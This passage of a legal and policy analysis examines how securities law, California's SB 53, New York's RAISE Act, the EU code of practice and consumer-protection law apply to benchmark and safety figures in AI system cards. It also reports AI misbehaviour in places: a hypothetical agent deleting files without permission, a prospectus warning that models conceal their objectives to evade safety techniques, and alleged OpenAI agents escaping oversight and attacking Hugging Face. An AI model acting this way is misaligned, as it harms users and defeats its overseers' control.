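Many selective claims are harder to classify. Suppose a developer runs twelve coding benchmarks and publishes only its three best scores. If it also writes that its model "leads in coding", omitting the other nine scores could make that statement misleading. But if it publishes the three scores without comment, it can argue that it made no claim about the rest. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court gave no guidance on when a half-truth becomes misleading.

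Whether a warning is misleading also depends on context. In May 2026 an appeals court dismissed a claim that the clothing retailer Gap misled investors by warning that it might misjudge demand when it had already done so for its plus-size range. According to Cornerstone Research, the court reasoned that clothing retailers misjudge demand all the time, so nobody would take the warning to mean that Gap hadn't already done so. By that logic, the sentence "our models sometimes make mistakes" doesn't imply that the newest model has made none.

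### Material without being statistically significant

Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy, and received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that investors had no case because the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. Investors had particular reason to care because Zicam nasal products brought in 70% of product revenue, as Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule* reports.

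Matrixx had also forecast that Zicam revenue would grow by 50% and then 80%, and had called the reports "completely unfounded and misleading". The law professor J. Robert Brown told the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry publication, that if the company hadn't made such comments, it probably wouldn't have had to mention the reports.

The same reasoning could apply to a safety test. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without permission in 3 of 400 test sessions, and its predecessor does so in none of 400. This is weak evidence that the new agent is worse, because if two equally safe models had three such incidents between them, one or the other would account for all three about a quarter of the time. But a business about to give the agent access to its files would want to know about the deletions, and so would an investor if the agent were the developer's main product.

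Statistical significance doesn't make a result material. On a test with 50,000 questions, a lead of 0.6 points could be statistically significant and still make no difference to any customer.

### Praise too vague to test

Lawyers call vague praise such as "our safeguards are very strong" puffery, and courts usually disregard it. A shareholder's complaint against the online lending platform Upstart, *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc.* (2026), quotes both vague and specific claims. Upstart's marketing chief presented the company as a "category of one", which is almost certainly puffery. Its technology chief said its newest AI model had an accuracy advantage of 171.2% over a benchmark model, which someone with the data could check.

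Shah, Riper and Nasta report in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* that companies facing AI lawsuits often argue that their optimistic statements were puffery. The defense makes sense for professional investors, who should know to ignore a word like "revolutionary". It fits system cards less well, because some of their readers can't tell which adjectives have a technical meaning.

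### The Cruise robotaxis

A case involving Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), is the clearest example so far of how a court treats technical claims. GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled its whole fleet. GM's shares fell 2% to 5% on each of three days as the facts emerged, and investors sued over statements going back to February 2021.

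In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* could continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the investors' factual allegations are true. The table summarizes her main rulings, using FindLaw's copy of the opinion.

| Statement | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cars are "fully driverless" | Dismissed | In context, this meant that nobody sat behind the wheel |
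| "The human out of the loop" | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but too little evidence that the speaker knew |
| Cars have "Level 4" autonomy | Continues against Cruise and two executives | Cars plausibly failed a published technical standard |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | Investors gave no figures for human drivers |
| Car stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Continues against Cruise and its chief executive | Account left out the dragging |

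GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that "fully driverless" meant driving without a safety driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that remote staff helped. So it didn't matter that Cruise allegedly had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

The Society of Automotive Engineers' standard requires a "Level 4" system to perform the entire driving task within the conditions it is designed for, and to bring the car to a safe stop when it can't continue. Investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time, and that the cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. A car that drives itself 97% of the time doesn't meet the standard, because it doesn't perform the entire task.

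The claim then had to pass the scienter test. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its operations chief, Wayne West, allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. The judge found no similar link between the data and GM's executives, so she dismissed the "Level 4" claims against them. She also dismissed the claims over the "human out of the loop" statements by Vogt's predecessor, Daniel Ammann, because nothing tied him to the data. Alston & Bird (2025) write that the court declined to dismiss those claims, but the dismissal appears later in the opinion.

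The ruling on human drivers is the most troubling for system cards. Investors alleged that if the driving public crashed at Cruise's rate, it would hit more than 27 children every day. The judge would not infer that human drivers did any better. Investors in a fraud case have to supply the comparison themselves, whereas the rules on investment performance require the company to supply it. A developer that claims its model is "safer than its rivals" and publishes no baseline may therefore be harder to sue than one that publishes a weak baseline.

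In February 2026 the judge also dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, which concerned statements that Cruise was ready for business without further research. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), the GM defendants hadn't made those statements themselves. Kim (2026), in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, reported that investors then asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. No jury had yet decided whether the "Level 4" statements were false.

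### Do definitions encourage vagueness?

Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) concludes that technical jargon can count against a company. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to avoid terms defined outside the company. "Our agent works like a senior engineer" is much safer than "our agent scores 84% under version 3 of the standard protocol", because nobody can prove the first claim false.

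This advice has a commercial cost, since customers want numbers when they compare models. The Cruise ruling also gives companies a reason to explain their looser terms. GM escaped liability for "fully driverless" because it had told people what the term meant. A developer that advertises "autonomous" coding would be better protected if its card explained that human contractors fix some of the errors.

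Most AI terms have no equivalent of the engineers' standard. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" danger levels come from its own framework, so a court could check whether a rating followed the framework in force at the time. But OpenAI can rewrite its framework before the next model, whereas Cruise couldn't rewrite the definition of Level 4. A definition written by someone else is a stronger check, provided developers can't avoid it by choosing a different word. Accounting rules prevent this by making the defined figure compulsory, so a company that calls its sales "robust" still has to report revenue.

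### How the SEC and the courts have handled AI claims

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over exaggerated claims about AI, often called AI washing. The investment adviser Delphia had said that it used clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, but it hadn't built that capability. Another adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought the cases under the rules for investment advisers, so it didn't need to show that any client had lost money.

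Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that the system initially ran on another company's technology. Presto had also claimed that its own later version eliminated the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help. The SEC charged the company with negligence and imposed no fine.

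Private companies can face charges too. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said the actual automation rate was effectively zero.

These cases involved technology that was missing or did far less than the company claimed. The Upstart lawsuit is closer to a dispute over a benchmark. Upstart uses AI to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and launched a new version, Model 22, in May 2025. In August it reported the 171.2% accuracy advantage and raised its 2025 revenue forecast from about $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion. In November it cut the forecast to $1.035 billion, saying Model 22 had overreacted to economic signals and reduced approvals. The shares fell 9.71%. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026)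 describes it as surprising that a lender got into trouble because its model was too cautious.

The 171.2% figure may be correct. A model can rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest and still overestimate everyone's risk, in which case the lender will turn away good customers. The investors would then have to show that a figure about accuracy misled them about approvals. The case may also depend on what executives knew when Upstart gave the figure on August 5, about a third of the way through the third quarter. Upstart admitted that it had "knowingly" made the model more conservative early in that quarter.

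Larger companies face similar suits, all based on unproven allegations. A pension fund claims that Microsoft hid problems with its Copilot assistants (Levine, 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*). Alphabet investors allege that the company promised a June launch for Gemini 3.5 Pro while the model's training results were disappointing (Levine, 2026, *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*). Investors in the advertising company AppLovin accuse it of overstating improvements in its AI models (EconoTimes, 2026, *AppLovin Investors Face Nov. 16 Deadline in AI Securities Suit*).

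Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. Only one included a Section 11 claim. The 15 cases made up 13% of the main types of securities class action but 73% of the loss in market value at the end of the periods in dispute, about $385 billion. That figure isn't an estimate of damages, because share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to any fraud.

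Investors have had modest results in AI-related suits. Shah and colleagues counted 51 such suits from 2020 to 2025, of which 65% alleged AI washing. In all nine early rulings on motions to dismiss, courts dismissed at least part of the case, though a partial dismissal can still allow the most important claim to proceed. Eight cases had settled by the end of January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with almost $13 million for securities class actions generally. One of the eight settled for $189 million, so the median is a poor guide to what a large developer might pay.

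Trials are rare, but in March 2026 a jury found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about how many Twitter accounts were fake.

### One selective score, element by element

Suppose the chief executive of a publicly traded AI developer says on an earnings call, "Our model scores 84% on the leading coding benchmark, four points ahead of its closest rival." Both scores are accurate. But the developer tried four harnesses on its own model and reported the best result, while the rival's 80% comes from one run with the standard harness. The developer's model scored 79% with that harness. Two months later an outside tester publishes the 79%, and the developer's shares fall 6%.

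The claim is probably a half-truth, because "ahead" suggests that both models took the same test. The executive would have been safer giving only the 84%. Whether the missing result is material depends on the business. If coding tools bring in most of the developer's revenue, investors would want to know that a four-point lead becomes a one-point deficit. The company could reply that neither gap is statistically significant on 500 tasks, but under *Matrixx* the missing result could still be material.

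Scienter would be much harder to prove. The developer can say that it used its own harness because its customers use it, which is a plausible innocent explanation. An email showing that the chief executive saw the 79% before the call would help investors a lot. If only the engineers saw it, the executive would be in the same position as GM's officers.

A statement on an earnings call is easy to connect with share trading, and courts would probably presume that the investors relied on it. The investors lost money, but they must show that the 79% caused the loss. If the developer cut its revenue forecast on the same day, they would have to separate the loss caused by the cut from the loss caused by the 79%. They would also need a way to calculate how much the inflated lead had added to the share price. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed the certification of a class action against Boeing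 because investors hadn't properly explained how they would calculate this kind of effect, according to Cornerstone Research.

So the investors would probably lose under Rule 10b-5 unless they had evidence from inside the company. If the same comparison had appeared in a prospectus, buyers with traceable shares could sue without that evidence. The SEC might have a case based on carelessness, even if the share price had never moved.

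### Would liability make system cards thinner?

Much of what developers put in system cards is voluntary. After *Macquarie*, a developer that says nothing about a subject is generally safe from private claims under Rule 10b-5(b), but each number it adds could become a half-truth. More liability might therefore lead developers to publish less.

Some evidence from finance supports this fear. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 lawsuits over companies' disclosures from 1996 to 2005 and found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. In a 2018 paper, Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found that companies published more earnings forecasts and made more voluntary filings when state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf.

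Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei found evidence of the opposite when they studied three legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of lawsuits. When the risk fell, companies published fewer forecasts, and the drop was mostly among companies with bad news. One explanation is that revealing bad news early leaves investors less time to buy at an inflated price, which reduces the damages the company might owe.

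These studies mostly concern forecasts, which can be wrong even when a company is honest and careful. A completed test carries less of that risk, and the scienter requirement protects a developer that makes an honest mistake. The fear is more convincing for a rule like Section 11, under which one miscounted benchmark could be expensive. The studies also suggest the effect of liability depends on the kind of news. Liability to investors might make developers more careful when reporting coding scores and quicker to admit that a safeguard had failed. But, as with a frank forecast, victims of misuse could quote the admission in court.

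Lawsuits may not deter large developers much. A $4 million settlement equals about half an hour of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and insurance often covers much of the cost. A large developer would probably pay far more than that, but much of the money would come from its current shareholders and go to people who bought its shares earlier.

The best compromise is probably to require developers to report a short list of core results and to keep the scienter standard for anything they add voluntarily. Developers then couldn't avoid liability by leaving out their worst core result, and they wouldn't have to fear a fraud judgment over an honest mistake in an optional table. A regulator would have to enforce the list, because a missing result is a pure omission, and private plaintiffs can't sue over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5.

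## Which laws already apply to the numbers in system cards?

Securities law doesn't apply to every large AI developer in the same way. Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November, and it reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI was still private and was expected to list in 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

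Anthropic's first annual report, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027. The form for that report has no item for benchmark scores or danger ratings, so Anthropic will have to discuss them only where they bear on a required subject, such as the main risks to its business.

### When a system card counts as a statement to investors

Rule 10b-5 covers statements made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of securities. It can apply to a system card even though the card doesn't offer shares and is meant mostly for customers, researchers and regulators. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a mining company had issued a press release playing down rumors of a large ore discovery. The Second Circuit held that a company's statement meets the "in connection with" requirement if it is reasonably calculated to influence investors, whether or not the company is trading its own shares.

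*In re Carter-Wallace* (1998) is closer to a system card. Carter-Wallace had advertised an epilepsy drug in medical journals, and investors argued that the advertisements hid its dangers. A lower court dismissed the claim because the advertisements were for doctors. The Second Circuit disagreed, since an analyst valuing a drug company might well read technical advertisements for its new drug. (The investors lost two years later because they hadn't shown intent or recklessness.)

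Under the Third Circuit's test in *Semerenko v. Cendant* (2000), the company must have published the statement in a medium on which a reasonable investor would rely, and the statement must have been material.

A system card probably passes the first part. Developers usually publish it on launch day, and market analysts use it, as Futurum did when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. The second part depends on the number and on the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that Anthropic earns over 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so a misleading coding score for a new Claude model could matter a great deal to its shareholders. The same mistake in a Gemini card might not be material to Alphabet's shareholders, who also own a huge advertising business. Equally misleading scores could therefore make one developer liable to investors but not another.

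OpenAI has no listed shares of its own, but Strauss and colleagues note that its partnerships with Shopify, Etsy and the chipmaker AMD made those companies' shares rise sharply. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a Microsoft shareholder might also lose money over a misleading OpenAI card. In *Semerenko*, the court revived a claim by investors in a takeover target over what the bidder had said about itself. But in *Menora Mivtachim v. Frutarom* (2022), the Second Circuit held that an acquirer's shareholders couldn't sue over what the acquired company had said about itself. Under that ruling, the Microsoft shareholder would probably lose in New York.

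A listed developer also has to follow Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving material information to favored analysts or shareholders before everyone else. Anthropic can still share unpublished scores with an evaluator such as METR, because the regulation covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, and it exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

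### Anthropic's prospectus and its system cards

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from inside the company. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

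That last warning affects how far readers can rely on a system card. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misaligned models "low" in its September card and called the alignment risk of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 "very low" in June. These ratings are consistent with the prospectus, because a card describes the models that Anthropic has tested and the prospectus describes what could happen later. But a reader who relies on a "low" rating would want to know that the company thinks the risk may become harder to measure.

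Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. He also reads the business plan as centered on AI that speeds up AI development, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times is therefore good news for investors, but it also puts the company close to one of its own danger thresholds.

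Coverage of Anthropic's prospectus has mostly concerned its warnings and finances rather than test scores. Whatever the prospectus says about the models, it doesn't include the system cards, because a company selling shares to the public for the first time can't incorporate outside documents into its registration statement by reference. Section 11 therefore applies only to what Anthropic wrote in the statement itself. Since a company can be liable under that section even for honest mistakes, Anthropic's lawyers had a good reason to keep benchmark tables out.

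Anthropic published its latest system card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two weeks after its prospectus became public but before its registration took effect. In that period, securities law restricts what a company can publish to promote its shares. Rule 169 protects factual business information of a kind that the company regularly releases to customers and others who aren't acting as investors. Most of a system card seems to qualify, but forecasts don't. A prediction about the next model would therefore have been riskier in that card than a score for the current one.

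### Why Regulation G doesn't cover benchmark scores

Benchmark scores fall outside Regulation G because they aren't financial measures. The rule also excludes ratios calculated only from operating statistics and GAAP figures.

A developer could still publish a number that falls under the rule. If it advertised "adjusted profit per million tokens", it would have to provide a reconciliation for the adjusted profit, but it wouldn't need one for "tokens processed per month". If management used a benchmark score to run the business and discussed the score in the part of the annual report that explains the company's results, the SEC's 2020 guidance on key performance indicators would apply.

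### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law explicitly allows a developer to put all this in a system card.

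Catastrophic risk means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain crimes or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

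SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban can apply to statements outside transparency reports, such as those on a launch page or in an interview. But it doesn't cover many of the numbers in a system card.

| Claim | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| "84% on a coding benchmark" | Not by itself |
| "Our model can't help a beginner make a virus" | Yes |
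| "Our filters block 99% of requests about chemical weapons" | Yes |
| "Our model gives unsafe advice in 1% of conversations about self-harm" | Probably not, because the harm comes one person at a time |

The state doesn't have to prove that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money. SB 53 exempts a statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely called the biological risk low after its model refused a third of the test questions would have acted in good faith, but not reasonably if it had no good reason to ignore the refusals. A developer whose engineer miscounted a few answers despite careful checks would probably meet both conditions. SB 53 is therefore harder on careless developers than Rule 10b-5, but more forgiving than Section 11.

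Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't require any particular test, baseline or common protocol. A voluntary method can therefore become a legal duty. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a version of each model that doesn't refuse requests, skipping that test breaks the law. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate, so developers have a reason to be vague. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

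A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The unredacted version would help an investigator check a score later, but not a customer choosing a model now.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is similar to SB 53. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), a developer must publish a safety framework and, by the time it deploys a model, a transparency report, which can be a system card. It must also send the state a confidential summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law expressly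 forbids materially false or misleading statements in what the developer sends the state.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good argument against writing a list of approved benchmarks into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report the number of attempts or which safeguards were on, since both are relevant to almost any test.

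The EU asks for much more detail. Under the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer of one of the most capable models gives a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report must explain:

- how the developer ran and scored its evaluations
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and across versions of the model and test settings
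- what access and resources it gave internal and external testers

It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three public reports they studied in 2025.

The code also sets general standards for evaluations, which should be rigorous and reproducible, with elicitation that at least matches what a realistic attacker could achieve. But the developer picks the tests, so two Model Reports may have no benchmark in common. The public may not see either report, because the code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

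| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public | The public, plus confidential summaries for the state | The AI Office |
| Required method | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | General standards, but the developer picks the tests |
| Required baseline | None | None | Human baseline where applicable |
| Same test for every developer | No | No | No |
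| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the code is voluntary. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for just the second and third quarters of 2026 would be about $855 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

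In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved developers from writing similar documents twice, but it could also have replaced a public report that had little detail with a fuller one that few people could read.

### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence in the framework, which OpenAI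 had written and could revise.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 didn't apply, which the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. The law probably didn't apply because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

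California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. On its first page, his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. His office had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

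No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That may change. Finding a misleading safety score often takes someone who can rerun the test, and Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Consumer-protection law

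Laws against deceptive advertising cover the numbers that SB 53 leaves out, including ordinary coding scores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a company advertises that tests prove a claim, it needs to have tests that prove it.

The FTC has already applied advertising law to an AI accuracy score. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A developer that tests a filter on last year's jailbreaks and advertises the result without saying so takes a similar risk.

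A 2024 settlement in Texas went further. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarized patients' records, and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to define any such metric in its advertisements and explain how it was calculated, unless an independent auditor had checked the claim. These terms are almost the same as the SEC's guidance on key performance indicators, but they apply to an AI safety score.

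States have also challenged broader safety claims. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on behalf of the public under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to PPC Land, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's advertisements to parents, which promised "always-on teen safety protections", with evidence of harm. A broad promise like this is harder to test than a benchmark claim, but a state can still use the company's own records to argue that it was false.

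### How records made for one law become evidence under another

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its filters block 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons, but reports in its confidential summary for New York that they block only 88% of new jailbreaks. A month later, its chief executive tells investors that the filters stop "virtually all" dangerous requests.

New York officials could compare the card with the summary and ask why the developer had published only the higher figure. If the developer had given California the same information, the state's attorney general could use it to argue that the card was misleading under SB 53. Investors would have a harder time because they would usually have to start with public records such as the card. If their case got far enough for them to demand the summary, they could use it to help show that the company knew about the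 88%.

Pao and colleagues see the Cruise robotaxi case as an early example, because the judge compared Cruise's public account of the accident with the regulatory record.

Connecticut's new AI law could make intent easier to prove. It requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Executives who receive these summaries will find it harder to argue, as GM's executives could, that nothing linked them to the data.

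Investor documents can also become evidence in other cases, such as a lawsuit by a victim of misuse. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend using one vocabulary in all these documents and keeping a record of the factual basis for each claim. Both practices would help readers. Pao and colleagues also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to measure against a formal definition. That may be sound legal advice, but following it would make system cards less useful.

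### Regulating AI through SEC disclosure

Strauss and colleagues would build on securities law instead of relying on separate AI statutes. Their model is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which combines prompt reports of material incidents with a yearly description of how the company manages cyber risk. The proposal has five parts:

1. The SEC would publish guidance on which AI risks and events are material.
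2. Companies would report material AI incidents under a new item on Form 8-K.
3. Annual reports would have a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, its main risks and its dependence on suppliers.
4. The SEC would keep bringing cases over false claims about AI.
5. Congress would reverse 2012 changes that let large companies raise money privately without reporting to the public.

They argue in part that companies now use 8-Ks mainly for good news. They had an AI model classify the tone of AI-related 8-Ks, and it rated about two-thirds as positive. Large technology companies filed very few. Over almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12 and Microsoft 10.

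Under the guidance, some safety numbers would be warning signs. If harmful outputs or successful jailbreaks rose significantly above a company's past rate, its lawyers would have to consider whether to file a report. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jailbreak tests each month, and the success rate rises from 2% to 3%. The increase is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would have to investigate, but it would file an 8-K only if the problem had a material effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances.

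This would give investors a baseline for tracking each company over time. It wouldn't make one developer's 3% comparable with another's, because each company could use its own tests. The proposal includes machine-readable labels for the main AI items in annual reports, but as with other shared formats, companies could use the same label for figures produced by different methods.

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the proposal. The cybersecurity rule mainly covers incidents that affect a company's own systems, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company's. If OpenAI had been listed, it might have had to report the attack under the new AI item once it expected investigations and lawsuits serious enough to matter to investors. As a private company, it had no such duty. Strauss and colleagues would extend the duty to more private companies by counting the people behind investment vehicles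 as separate shareholders, and by making companies register once they had raised $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. This part of the proposal would matter most for OpenAI and whichever large developer comes next, since Anthropic and SpaceX are now listed.

### What investor materiality leaves out

Investor materiality appeals to Strauss and colleagues partly because courts and company boards already understand it. But because shareholders can't lose more than a company is worth, the standard can leave out most of a catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $100 million, or about 0.15% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. An investor might reasonably ignore the risk, but the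 people who would bear the other 90% of the damage would want to know about it. They can't count on insurance to cover their losses, either. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Smaller harms can be overlooked too. Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to the company. His examples of people AI has already harmed include a doctor whose skills declined through relying on an algorithm and a content moderator who had to label traumatic material. Few of these cases would be material to any developer's shareholders.

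He suggests that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. Anthropic already has a related legal duty. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests with those of people its conduct materially affects, as the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. OpenAI's main company has the same legal form. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. The report must include facts measured against standards the board has chosen.

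Those reports could include safeguard failure rates and danger scores, even if investors wouldn't care about them. But the law lets the board choose its own standards and generally doesn't require an outside check. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe its efforts more than its results. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so a hospital or a victim of misuse that owns no shares can't. At a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

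## Who checks the numbers, and how are errors corrected?

Most laws that apply to system cards punish developers for a misleading number only after someone has found it. Finance has a chain of checks that catches many errors sooner. The company keeps records and maintains internal controls, its executives sign the accounts, an outside firm audits them, and a regulator inspects the auditors. AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their judgments about risk, but hardly any outsiders check the benchmark scores.

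### Records and internal controls

Since 1977, US law has required listed companies to keep accurate records of their transactions and maintain internal controls, which are routine procedures that prevent or catch errors. For example, a company might stop salespeople from recording a sale without a signed contract, and have a clerk compare recorded sales with bank deposits each month.

A test log is the benchmark equivalent of an invoice. A complete log would include the exact model version, the harness and its settings, everything the model wrote, and the grader's verdict. Developers could also number every test run before it starts, as companies do with invoices, so that a reviewer would notice a gap if a disappointing run were missing.

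In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. With 16 people, one answer changes the result by about six percentage points. METR considered the survey too weak to establish the conclusion but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. A second employee could have caught the mistake before publication by recounting the answers.

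### A name on the card

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have told the auditor about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An executive who willfully signs a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

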